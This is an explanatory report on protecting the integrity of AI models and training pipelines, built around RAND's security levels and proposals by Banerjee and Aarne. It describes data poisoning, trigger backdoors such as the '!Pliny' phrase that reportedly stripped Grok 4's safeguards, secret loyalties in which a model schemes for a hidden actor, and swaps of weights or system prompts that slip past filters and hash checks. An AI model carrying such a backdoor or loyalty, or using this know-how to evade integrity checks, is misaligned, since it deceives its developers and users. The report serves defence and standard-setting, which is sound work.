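# Security standards for the integrity of AI models and training pipelines

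## Integrity and the five security levels

An AI model has integrity when the model, its training data and the infrastructure behind it are free from secret or unauthorised changes. The idea comes from information security, where integrity is one of three properties to protect, alongside confidentiality and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and a thief breaches it by copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Availability means that a system works when people need it, and an attacker breaches it by flooding an AI data centre with traffic until it can no longer serve customers. An attacker who plants a hidden behaviour in a model before its release breaches integrity without stealing anything or taking anything offline, and the developer may sell the model for months without knowing that it was changed.

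In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that developers and governments have neglected integrity. Outages cost developers money within the hour, so developers already have a reason to prevent them, and RAND, the American research organisation, has studied confidentiality in detail. Banerjee and Aarne concede that a tampered model would also damage a company's reputation, but they think this incentive has so far led to little work on the problem.

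### How a model is made

Developers build a large language model in three stages. In pre-training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts an enormous body of text, much of it scraped from public websites and code repositories. In post-training, the developer uses smaller, mostly private datasets, such as example answers and people's ratings of the model's replies, to turn the model into an assistant with particular behaviors and limits. In deployment, the developer copies the finished weights to the servers that answer customers' requests. The training pipeline consists of the data, code, machines and people involved in these stages.

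An attacker can target any of these stages. Data poisoning means adding material to training data to change what the model learns. For pre-training data, this may only require publishing text where a developer's scrapers will find it. Poisoning post-training data usually requires inside access, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that if a developer trains on user feedback, a group of users could prompt the model to give bad answers and then reward those answers with a thumbs-up. Someone who has broken into the deployment servers can replace the approved weights with a compromised set, which is one form of swap attack.

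Poisoned data is hard to deal with because a model's behaviour isn't written in lines that someone can inspect, as it is in ordinary software. A programmer who wants to sabotage a bank's payment system has to alter its code, and a colleague can read the altered line or compare the file with yesterday's. A model's behaviour comes from training on trillions of words, and a poisoned document changes it through small adjustments to the same weights that countless innocent documents also adjust. The finished weights contain no record of which document changed which number. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that an attacker can bias a model this way without leaving obvious traces in the finished system. How far researchers can overcome this by screening the data before training or probing the weights afterwards is disputed.

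### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two kinds of model tampering by what the attacker wants. Model sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or less efficient, while model subversion makes it serve the attacker.

Sabotage has precedents outside AI. In a separate essay, Banerjee cites Operation Merlin, in which the CIA fed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran, and Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to sabotage AI models at present levels of capability, but expect it to become plausible once weapons programmes depend on AI. They also consider sabotage relatively easy to catch, because developers constantly measure their models' performance. Banerjee's essay is less confident about detection, because an attack might make a model worse at real work without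 lowering its benchmark scores, and a developer who does notice a drop may struggle to find the cause. Stuxnet seems to support this caution, since the centrifuge operators were also monitoring their equipment.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three kinds of subversion and treat systematic bias as the mildest. A model poisoned in this way leans the same way on every relevant question, for example in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. Testers can detect the bias by asking enough political questions, but agreeing on what a neutral answer would look like is harder. Banerjee and Aarne expect any government assessment of bias to become a political fight.

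A basic backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger might be a phrase or a feature of the setting. For example, a model might start to write subtly insecure code when it sees signs that it is working on US government code. Banerjee and Aarne also imagine a military drone that works normally until its camera picks up a certain marking on the battlefield. Backdoors are already feasible, and one seems to have come about by accident. According to Banerjee, xAI trained its model Grok 4 on posts from X that were full of material by "Pliny the Liberator", a security researcher who publishes prompts for getting round models' safety rules. Users could then remove the model's safeguards by typing "!Pliny". Banerjee and Aarne credit the same researcher with deliberately creating a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 through text in public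 code repositories. In his earlier essay, however, Banerjee mentions no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned any repositories, so either he learned more in between or the deliberate case deserves some caution.

An attacker choosing a backdoor's trigger faces a trade-off between damage and secrecy. A backdoor that fires in every American codebase would do vast damage, but Banerjee thinks it quite plausible that someone would find it by accident during testing before release. One that fires only on an obscure string such as "var_47" is far easier to hide, but affects only code that contains the string. He says the trade-off could weaken as models improve, because one person could do great harm with a password that unlocks a very capable model without safeguards, even if nobody else ever types it. Banerjee describes this as a quick thought that he has not fully tested.

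The third kind is the secret loyalty, an intentionally instilled, undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. It needs no trigger. In what Banerjee and Aarne call the sophisticated version, the model schemes for that actor, planning and concealing its purpose in whatever situations it meets. They say this differs from a backdoor mainly in how capable the model is. The same poisoned data might give a weak model a crude bias but lead a strong one to scheme patiently. In 2026 they judged that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme this way, but might acquire them in the near future. They are also unsure whether an outsider could instil a sophisticated loyalty by poisoning public text, because that may take more precision than the method allows.

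Banerjee's own worry about secret loyalties depends on two assumptions, which he finds plausible but holds without much confidence. The first is that training can reliably instil a chosen disposition, and the second is that it is hard to prove a model has that disposition. An attacker needs both to hold at once, since he cannot count on getting the loyalty he wants if training is imprecise, or keep it secret if auditors become good at detecting dispositions.

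### RAND's attackers and levels

The best-known attempt to define how well developers should protect frontier models (those at or near the limit of current capability) concerns theft. RAND wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) to give developers and policymakers a common language for how much security different measures actually provide. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and built the scheme in four steps.

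RAND first graded attackers by the resources available to an operation. It then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery, extortion, a spy who applies for a job, and military takeover of the building. RAND could point to real cases of most of them. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a USB cable, sold for $180, that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Next, the experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker. By these scores, eight vectors were infeasible for the three lower grades but feasible for at least one of the top two. Finally, RAND assigned security measures to levels. A measure against a vector generally enters at the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on that vector, though RAND adjusted the results over rounds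 of consultation with the experts.

RAND grades attackers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5. The table condenses the definitions, which are reprinted in a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The table's figures are rough ceilings for a single operation.

| Attacker | Staff | Duration | Budget | Starting position | Matching level |
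|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access | SL3 |
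| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

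Insiders fit awkwardly in the middle of a scale that ranks attackers by money and manpower. RAND put them in OC3 because a robust defence against them costs about as much as one against a crime syndicate, though the two defences overlap only partly.

RAND defines each security level, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker it should withstand. An SL3 system can "likely thwart" OC3. The wording for SL5 is weaker, in that one could plausibly claim that such a system thwarts most OC5 operations. RAND also gives each level a benchmark, which is a list of the measures it estimates to be the minimum. Each list includes all the measures from the levels below it.

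A developer reaches SL1 mostly through ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login and a log of who opened the weights. For SL2, the developer keeps the weights only on servers and has an accredited outside firm test the defences. At SL3, even authorised staff must access the weights through an interface that makes copying difficult, two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and the developer runs an insider-threat programme with background checks. From SL4 onwards, the developer also uses hardware at the critical points, to limit how fast data can leave and to protect the weights in use through confidential computing, in which the processor shields data even while working on it. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except in production use. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

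In 2024 no developer could reach SL5. RAND considered it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also said that its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

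### Theft and tampering in RAND's text

RAND's study does not cover attackers who want to change the weights without stealing them. RAND states in the scope chapter that the study focuses "exclusively on the risk from theft, copying, or mimicry of the weights". It acknowledges that protecting a model's integrity and availability also plays an important role in security, but does not discuss this further there. In the chapter on attacks, RAND gives training data poisoning as an example of a vector it left out, because poisoning is less likely to form part of an attempt to steal weights.

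Under one SL3 measure, the developer keeps a "gold image", a read-only reference copy of all software that affects the security of the weights, and frequently compares the running copies with it. A mismatch may mean a break-in. RAND notes that this technique is also critical for the integrity of the system, a separate goal that is "not the focus of our report", and that a developer could extend the technique for that purpose. The report's conclusion lists integrity among the subjects for further work, in a sentence about the components of AI systems "beyond their weights". Read strictly, that sentence does not cover tampering with the weights themselves.

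The experts also counted an attack as successful only if it directly helped the attacker steal weights. Their scores informed which measures went into each level, so RAND made no finding about how well SL1 to SL5 would hold against tampering. Some measures would clearly hinder tampering, such as requiring a second approver for sensitive code or keeping access logs that nobody can edit. Others restrict only outgoing data. In one SL3 arrangement, authorised users may upload code and data to the server that holds the weights but can take out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. That limit makes copying a model of a terabyte or more impractically slow, but it does not slow down an attacker who wants to put something on the server.

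RAND's scheme can at least be adapted to other assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept its five grades of attacker and wrote new levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. They list 44 attack vectors, six of them new. But algorithmic insights are also secrets, and the new levels protect them from people who want to learn them. The list includes data poisoning as a way to make a model leak insights.

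A developer can look up roughly what it would take to stop a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee from stealing a model. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for tampering that maps the threats, defines levels and gives concrete guidance. The draft standard that the SL5 Task Force published in 2026 and a proposal for levels from IAPS address parts of this gap, but nobody has yet adopted a set of integrity levels.

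## What a standard would have to protect

Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour has more targets than a thief, who needs to reach only the weights. They can tamper with anything that helps to produce or run the weights, from web pages that will later be scraped for training data to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a customer's question. Proposals for an integrity standard differ over how to grade protection, but all have to cover roughly the same assets.

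Banerjee and Aarne focus on the weights, the training data and the filters that screen the data. The table extends their reasoning to the rest of the pipeline. "Exists" in the last column means that a developer could put the control in place now, not that frontier developers have done so.

| Asset | What an attacker could change | Main controls | What an assessor could inspect | Exists today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
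| Public data | Text on websites and in code repositories, before collection | Source records, isolation, screening | Addresses and dates, quarantine decisions | Records and isolation exist; reliable screening needs research |
| Purchased data | Examples or ratings, at the supplier or on the way | Signed deliveries, closer scrutiny of suppliers | Supplier's signatures, spot checks | Signing exists; proof of how the supplier made the data needs research |
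| Synthetic data | The model that writes the data, or its instructions | A record of which model wrote each sample | The generating model's hash and history | Records exist; finding hidden traits needs research |
| Data filters | The filter itself, or the examples used to train it | Multi-party authorisation, hashes, planted test samples | Change log, results on planted samples | Exists, but a subtly weakened filter is hard to rule out |
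| Training code and libraries | How the program loads data or updates weights | Review, signing, a list of permitted programs | Review history, signatures | Exists on ordinary servers; partial on AI chips |
| Graders and reward models | Which answers earn a reward | Code review, or a full integrity record for a trained grader | Hashes, a sample of answers scored again | Partial |
| Documents that specify behaviour | A rule, or the whole text | Version history, multi-party authorisation | Change history, signed final text | Exists for the text; proof that a model learned from it needs research |
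| Checkpoints | The saved file, or the training between two saves | Signing on saving, verification on loading | Signed file lists, training curves | Exists for files; needs research for the training itself |
| Evaluation tools | Test questions, scoring or results | Hashes, signed results, an independent second run | Results tied to one checkpoint's hash | Exists for the tools; how much the tests can find is disputed |
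| Served weights | The approved files | Comparison with an approved hash, attestation | Hash reports, approval records | Exists for files on disk; partial for running chips |
| System prompts | The standing instructions | Multi-party authorisation, hashes | Approved text, record of changes | Exists for fixed text |
| Logs | Entries that would expose an attack | Write-once storage, linked hashes, separate copies | Whether the copies agree | Exists |

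Assessors already have checklists that touch on many of these subjects. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists controls for the integrity of models and related files in every phase, from design to operation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell auditors to ask about controls on data handling, access to models and the integrity of updates. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, includes the "linkage between dataset, model, and pipeline config" among the topics of its AI specification. An auditor can use such a list to confirm that a control exists, but would have to examine how the control works to judge whether it would stop a bribed engineer or a foreign intelligence service.

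### Hashes and signatures

Most integrity controls rely on hashing, which computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit number whether the file is a terabyte of weights or a one-line note, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different number. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer who has recorded a file's hash can therefore compute it again later to learn whether the file has changed, though not what changed or who changed it.

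This fails if the attacker can also replace Monday's note. A digital signature prevents that. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly this content. An attacker who alters both the file and its hash still cannot produce a valid signature without stealing the private key.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes how to sign AI models. The specification, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), is an open format that any developer can adopt. The signing program computes a hash for every file that belongs to the model, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to alter the model to sign it. The manifest can also cover configuration files,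 datasets and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that a model reads. Because one signature covers all these files, an attacker can't change any of them undetected, even if the weights stay the same.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, describes signing and verification in more detail. Its editors came from Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters. The program can hash portions of extremely large files separately, and it puts the manifest into a standard form before signing. The recipient first decides whose signature to accept, then checks the signature on the manifest, then recomputes the hashes of the files on its own disk and compares each one with the manifest. Verification fails if any hash doesn't match.

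Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used the format to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. IBM uses it for its Granite models, and its verification instructions have the user enter the IBM address that should have signed the files. In both cases, the signature protects the model on its way from the publisher to the customer. OpenSSF considers this handover important because the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that deploys it.

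A valid signature proves that a particular signer vouched for particular files. If someone poisoned the training data before the model was signed, the signature will still be valid. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts this and treats each signature as a claim by a named party. The simplest claim is that a model has a certain hash. A signer can also claim that a certain process produced the model from certain inputs, or that the model achieved a certain score on a test. A recipient who discovers a false claim can stop trusting the signer. This is reasonable between companies that deal with each other for years, but it offers less protection against a spy, who may need only one false claim to succeed.

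An insider could change the weights between the end of training and publication, and a signature made at publication would then cover the altered files. The coalition therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. It also wants recipients to verify the files after downloading them and, ideally, again just before loading them into memory.

The coalition also describes three maturity levels for model signing. At the first, a developer signs the finished files. At the second, the developer also links the signature of a derived model to the signatures of the models it came from. The third adds structured records of how the model was made and automatic rules that reject models without acceptable records. The first level is available to anyone today. The third level's records were still under development in 2025, when Maruseac and colleagues listed details of the training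 data and hardware among the things they hoped to add to the format.

### Data and the filters that screen it

For public data, the controls have to begin where the data enters the company, because the company cannot stop strangers from publishing poisoned text. A hash taken when the scraper downloads a page can show that the downloaded copy has not changed since, but not whether the page was already poisoned.

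*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies. It would require a developer to receive all outside data in a staging area that is physically separate from its internal systems. Automated detectors then look for poisoning attempts and other hostile content. Data that passes can move on, while data that the detectors flag or can't classify goes into quarantine, where people review all of it, or at least a sample large enough to test how well the detectors work. The developer also records which version of a detector screened which data, so that it can rescreen old data when a much better detector becomes available. This record-keeping looks like one of the most useful requirements for the effort involved, because developers may reuse a dataset for years and nobody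 today can recognise every kind of poison in it.

Thiergart and colleagues admit that reliable detection is an open research problem and that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An assessor could confirm that every file was screened, but not that the screening worked.

Buying data from a known supplier gives only limited protection. The supplier can sign the data so that nobody can alter it in transit without detection, but a signature can't show whether one of the supplier's workers took money to mark bad answers as good. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to scrutinize data from outside firms more closely, and they leave to further research how a supplier could prove what happened before delivery. They also suspect that developers vet post-training data less strictly than scraped text, because developers expect attacks from the public internet and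 may underestimate the threat from their own insiders.

Banerjee and Aarne want a record of which model generated each sample of synthetic data, because of an effect called subliminal learning. A model with some trait can pass it to a second model through data unrelated to the trait, if both come from the same base model. A person reading the samples would find nothing wrong with them, so knowing which model generated them may be more informative than reading them. The integrity of a new model therefore depends partly on the models that generated its training data, and on the models that generated the training data for those earlier models.

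Once the data is inside, the developer has to keep it unchanged. Banerjee and Aarne suggest using write-once storage, where a saved file can't be overwritten, keeping copies in different places, and regularly recomputing the hashes. An attacker may still be able to point the training program at a different dataset, so the program has to check the hash of whatever it loads. Write-once storage is also inconvenient, because a developer who finds somebody's medical records in a stored batch can't edit the batch and has to write a new version and explain the replacement in the log.

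Developers constantly change data for good reasons. They strip out web formatting, drop duplicates, apply filters and convert the text into numbers. Each step produces a new file with a new hash, so the hash of the original can't be used to check the result. A transformation log links each output to its input. Each entry records the hashes of both files, the program and its version, and the person who started the job. If poisoned data turns up later, an investigator can trace it back to the step where it entered. Each entry should also contain the hash of the previous entry, because an attacker would want to edit the log. Changing an old entry then means rewriting every later one, and a separate copy of the latest hash would still expose the change.

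The filters also need protection. Banerjee and Aarne describe two ways to attack them. In an algorithm swap attack, someone replaces the approved filter with a less accurate one. Comparing hashes would catch this. In an algorithm degradation attack, someone interferes while the developer is still building the filter, for example by corrupting the examples that teach it to recognize poisoned data. Comparing hashes would not catch this, because the approved version is itself faulty.

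Banerjee and Aarne propose testing the filter with canaries, which are known-malicious documents that a tester slips into the incoming data. If the filter catches them, it is still working at least to that extent. If it misses them, someone may have compromised it. The developer has to keep a list of the canaries and remove any that get through, because they would otherwise poison the model. The tester also needs to change the canaries and keep them secret, since an attacker who has seen them can build a filter that catches them but lets his own malicious documents through.

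Filters are unusual because their integrity depends heavily on secrecy. An attacker who knows exactly how a filter works can privately revise poisoned data until it passes. Banerjee and Aarne therefore suggest dividing the work between teams, so that one handles spam, for example, and another handles steganography (hiding messages in innocent-looking content). They concede that this lowers productivity and leaves only a few researchers who understand the whole system. Secrecy also complicates outside assessment, because anyone who inspects the filter could leak it. An assessor might do better to plant new test samples and check whether the filter catches them.

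### Code, graders and written rules

Training code resembles ordinary software, so the usual software security methods suit it. The most important is multi-party authorisation. An engineer proposes a change, a colleague reads it, both approve it with their own keys, and the system blocks any version that lacks the second approval. This prevents a single dishonest or hacked employee from altering the code.

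Thiergart and colleagues go further for what they call weight enclaves, the isolated parts of a network that hold the most sensitive models. Machines there would run only tested and signed code, and even the small operations that run on the AI chips would need signatures. Their draft bans interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command and sees the result at once. Because this would severely restrict AI researchers, the draft allows experiments with unreviewed code outside the enclaves, in confined machines with few privileges. For operations on the weights themselves, one of the two approvers must hold the highest of five clearance grades, and the developer can split a cryptographic key so that neither approver can act alone.

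A second approver only helps if he can tell a bad change from a good one. He can do that by reading forty altered lines of code, but ten million documents are too many to read, so when he approves a dataset he is relying on the log and the test results. Some companies may want a language model to do the reading, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers can write code designed to mislead such a reviewer. Two people can also collude, and an executive may be able to override the requirement for a second approval.

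Graders are less familiar targets than code, and possibly better ones. During post-training, a grader scores the model's answers, and the training algorithm pushes the model towards answers that score well. If the grader gives slightly higher marks to programs with a certain security flaw, the model will learn to write the flaw even if its training data contains no poisoned documents. A grader for arithmetic may be a few lines of code that compare an answer with the correct one, which colleagues can review. To score a quality like politeness, developers often use a reward model trained on people's ratings. A reward model has its own weights and training data, so the developer needs a complete integrity record for it as well. An assessor could take a sample of answers, score them again with the approved grader and compare the results with the logged scores. This would detect a grader that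 had been swapped, but not one that was already compromised when the developer approved it.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company's models should behave. If a developer uses such a document to write or grade training examples, one altered sentence could affect thousands of them. The text is easy to protect because it is short enough for several people to read every change. Banerjee and Aarne would also like the developer to prove to users that it trained a model on a particular document. This is much harder, because a signed log can establish that the document entered the pipeline, but the model may still have learned something else.

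### One batch from collection to deployment

Suppose a developer's scraper downloads 50,000 files from public code repositories. If the developer used all the controls described so far, the files would pass through these checks before training:

1. The scraper notes the address, time and hash of each file, and signs the list with its own key.
2. The screening machine verifies the scraper's signature, recomputes the 50,000 hashes and confirms that its filter matches the approved version. It removes 2,000 files and signs a new list of 48,000 that refers back to the first.
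3. A preparation program verifies the second list and converts the files into the numbers that a model reads. It signs a record with the hash of what went in, the hash of its own code and the hash of what came out.
4. The storage system verifies that record and writes the batch to write-once storage.
5. The training program recomputes the batch's hash as it loads the data.

An assessor could choose any of the 50,000 files and trace it through the pipeline. At every handover, a machine compares each file with a hash that someone signed beforehand.

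Then training begins, and there is nothing to compare with. In its simplest form, a training step is

*new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient*

The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. It depends on the current weights and the data in that step. The adjustment changes the weights slightly but the hash completely. Nobody can tell from the new hash whether the change was a legitimate small adjustment or an attacker's edit. Nobody could have approved the hash in advance either, because the only way to learn the right hash is to carry out the calculation. Banerjee and Aarne describe the difficulty as the lack of a stable reference hash during training.

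An attacker who controls the training machines could use this gap by feeding in his own data for a few minutes at, say, step 60,000 and then letting the run continue. The developer would save the next checkpoint, compute its hash and sign it. The signature would be valid, and the log of approved data would still look complete.

Developers can narrow the gap by signing each checkpoint when they save it and verifying it before they resume training, which protects the file while it is stored. They can also monitor the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors. Banerjee and Aarne point out that adding random noise to the weights makes the loss jump, and the change stands out against earlier checkpoints. Setting weights to zero also leaves an obvious trace. These signs would expose crude damage, but a training batch that teaches one rare behaviour might not change the average error enough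 for anyone to notice.

A complete record would be more convincing. Banerjee and Aarne list what a developer might keep for every step, including the weights before and after, the gradients, the data, the random seeds and the internal state of the training algorithm. They expect this to overwhelm storage. If the weights take up one terabyte and the run has 100,000 steps, saving one copy per step would take 100,000 terabytes for the weights alone. Storing only a hash for each step would take about three megabytes. The developer could later use those hashes to prove that nobody had rewritten the history, but checking the calculations would require repeating the steps, and ordinary training runs don't repeat exactly.

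The fixed checks resume when pre-training ends, and the developer immediately signs the final checkpoint. Post-training then changes the weights, which opens the same gap again. Afterward, evaluators test a specific file and include its hash in their signed results. They also need to protect their tools, since an attacker could alter the tests so that a compromised model passes. Having a second team run the same tests on separate machines would make such an attack harder.

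Before release, developers often quantise the model, which means rounding its weights to less precise numbers so that it runs faster. This changes the files and therefore their hashes, and the Coalition for Secure AI requires a new signature for it. Quantisation is much easier to verify than training, because another machine can repeat the conversion and compare the result. Two people then approve the exact converted files, and the servers check them before loading. The developer then has good evidence about what went into training and what happened to the model afterwards, but weaker evidence about the training itself, in which the model acquired its behaviour.

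### Swap attacks on a running model

An intruder who swaps the weights can train the poisoned version elsewhere, without interfering with the developer's own training. Banerjee and Aarne worry about this more than about crude edits to the weights, because a properly trained replacement has no missing numbers or sudden jump in loss that would reveal it. The intruder needs a model good enough to pass for the real one, and might get it by stealing the original weights and training them further. Preventing theft would therefore also help prevent tampering.

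The defence is to compare a hash of the served weights with the approved one, both before loading and at intervals while the model runs. In practice, the weak point is the machine that makes the comparison, because someone who fully controls the server can make it report the approved hash while it runs different weights. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore ideally use a hardware-enforced channel.

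Attestation is meant to supply this. In Thiergart and colleagues' version, an AI chip measures its basic software as it starts up, signs the measurements with a key protected by the hardware and sends them to another machine for checking. The server around the chip doesn't have to be trustworthy. But the measurements cover only the chip's identity and software, so the trusted software would still have to check the weights as it loads them. The hardware isn't fully ready either. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial designs aren't built to withstand physical attack. Chipmakers have to build such features in before manufacturing starts, so suitable chips for a standard written today might be years away.

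Customers of a closed model are less able than the developer to check its integrity, because they receive answers over the internet and have no files to hash. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to prove to users which model and system prompt are in use. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's own words, and an intruder can replace it as well as the model.

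A swapped system prompt could be especially dangerous together with a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne mention that a malicious prompt could contain the backdoor's password. An attacker who can edit the system prompt avoids the usual trade-off between damage and secrecy, because he can choose a password that no tester would type and later insert it into every conversation at once. A fixed prompt is easy to hash. But many products assemble the prompt for each request from the date, the available tools and the customer's instructions. The developer can approve the template and the program that fills it in, but can't approve every finished prompt in advance.

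### Choices of scope

A standard would have to specify whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. Model signing was developed for models that are published and downloaded, and an integrity standard could also apply only from publication onward. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve a model before "production deployment", which could be read to include or exclude a model that only employees use. Thiergart and colleagues, by contrast, take as a primary case a laboratory that is close to automating AI research and gets more value from using its models internally than from selling access to them.

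The case for including internal models seems strong. A compromised model that writes training data or code for its successor could compromise that successor too, before customers see either model. But researchers try out many checkpoints, and requiring two signatures for every experiment would slow them down badly. Banerjee and Aarne already fear that the lost productivity from their controls will keep companies from adopting them. A standard could instead require full approval only when an internal model gains the ability to change training data, code or weights, and let the rest run under confinement.

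Whether a standard should cover sabotage of the training infrastructure is harder to decide. An attacker might introduce bugs or inefficiencies that slow a developer down without changing the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne exclude such attacks from their report, although they consider them quite plausible, especially during an intense race between the United States and China. Thiergart and colleagues leave part of the decision to the developer. Their draft borrows from the American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and how many of those rules apply depends on whether the developer is worried only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and other threats.

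It would be sensible for an integrity standard to cover unauthorised changes to training code whatever their purpose, and to leave power cuts and overloaded networks to the rules on availability. Excluding all slowdowns would keep the standard focused on what the model does, but an assessor who finds a malicious change in a training library may not know whether its author wanted to waste computing time or alter the weights. The same review and signing rules apply to the library in both cases.

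Banerjee and Aarne also limit their proposals to frontier systems, to spare smaller developers the expense. But the filter that screens a frontier model's data, the reward model that grades its answers and the model that writes its synthetic examples may all be much smaller and cheaper than the frontier model. A rule based on a model's size or cost could exempt all of these, even though an attacker could use any of them to change the frontier model.

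## The case for extending the existing levels

Many of the measures that help keep spies from copying a model, such as guarded buildings, vetted staff and chips that run only signed code, also help keep them from altering it. Banerjee and Aarne propose adding integrity to RAND's security levels for model theft, rather than creating a separate scale for tampering. They ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency whose catalogues of security controls many companies already use, to write voluntary standards for frontier developers. NIST would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models.

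### Three levels of integrity protection

The standards would cover both secrecy and integrity, with integrity protections at SL3, SL4 and SL5. Each level should withstand the matching grade of attacker on RAND's scale, from OC3 to OC5. Banerjee and Aarne want SL3 written first, then SL4 and SL5, because defences against OC4 and OC5 attackers need more research before developers can rely on them.

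Banerjee and Aarne list seven subjects for the standards. Four concern development: where the data came from, how model versions are identified, who may make changes and with whose approval, and what insiders are doing. The other three concern deployment: hash checks on the served weights, proof to users of which model and system prompt they are using, and proof of which behavioural document was used in training. They don't assign these subjects to levels, so NIST would still have to decide, for example, whether users should get proof of the system prompt at SL3 or only at SL5.

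Supporters of extending the existing levels argue that a single standard would give companies clearer guidance, while separate ones would split the requirements across competing frameworks. A security team with two frameworks has to check every safeguard against both, and the two may conflict. For instance, a secrecy standard might limit how many people can read the training code, while an integrity standard asks for more reviewers. If one group writes both sets of rules, it has to resolve that conflict itself, whereas two groups could leave it to the developer.

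In a later post, Banerjee calls for an integrity standard "similar to the SL5 Standard". This could mean a separate document modeled on the SL5 Standard or new chapters within it, so the phrase is compatible with the earlier proposal.

Others already use the top level to cover more than theft. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to protect American AI from "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage". Nevo was also the first author of the RAND study that defined the levels for theft alone. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, includes manipulation by hostile states among the dangers that the SL5 Task Force should address.

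The best reason for a shared standard is that most integrity attacks begin with a step that stealing the weights also requires, which is getting inside the company. Banerjee and Aarne divide a typical integrity attack into two phases. The attackers first gain access through the company's network, stolen credentials or an insider, and then interfere with the training process. In the scenario that opens their report, Chinese operatives send deceptive emails to employees of an AI company, take over the accounts of several pre-training engineers and gain lasting access to its systems. They work out how the data filters function, then flood public code repositories with poisoned code that the filters will miss. A developer who had caught the stolen accounts in the first week would have prevented both the poisoning and any attempt by the operatives to steal the weights.

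The tampering in this scenario also depends on stealing secret information about how the filters work. A stolen signing key would similarly let a saboteur sign a poisoned model himself.

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge one large exception. An attacker who only poisons public data doesn't have to break into anything, so the defences against the first phase don't apply.

### RAND's levels for algorithmic insights

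RAND has already extended its levels to another asset. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for algorithmic insights and renamed the original levels weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5).

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues largely repeated the procedure of the first study. Twenty experts, half of them in person, took part in a workshop in May 2025 and judged which attacks each grade of attacker could carry out and which defences would hold. The team turned these yes-or-no judgements into five-point scores and, in effect, subtracted one score from the other. This showed where a level was too weak or too strong for its attacker, and the team then adjusted the levels.

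Someone could run the same exercise for tampering. The main change would be to count an attack as successful if it altered a model's behaviour without the developer noticing. The insight levels appeared 14 months after the workshop, so a first set of integrity levels might take a year or two. That is fast for a security standard, and starting from nothing would probably take longer.

The insight levels also suggest how much integrity levels could reuse from the weight levels. ISL1 consists almost entirely of measures from the weight levels, with a few additions such as intrusion detection and switching off macros (small programs inside office documents) by default. The higher insight levels differ more and more from the weight levels, because an insight can leak in a conversation. At ISL3, the developer divides its secrets into compartments with codewords, and staff sign a separate nondisclosure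 agreement for each. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments and employees face strict rules on foreign travel. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and RAND lists on-site living quarters among the measures. Integrity levels could likewise share basic security measures with the weight levels and add more specialised ones towards the top.

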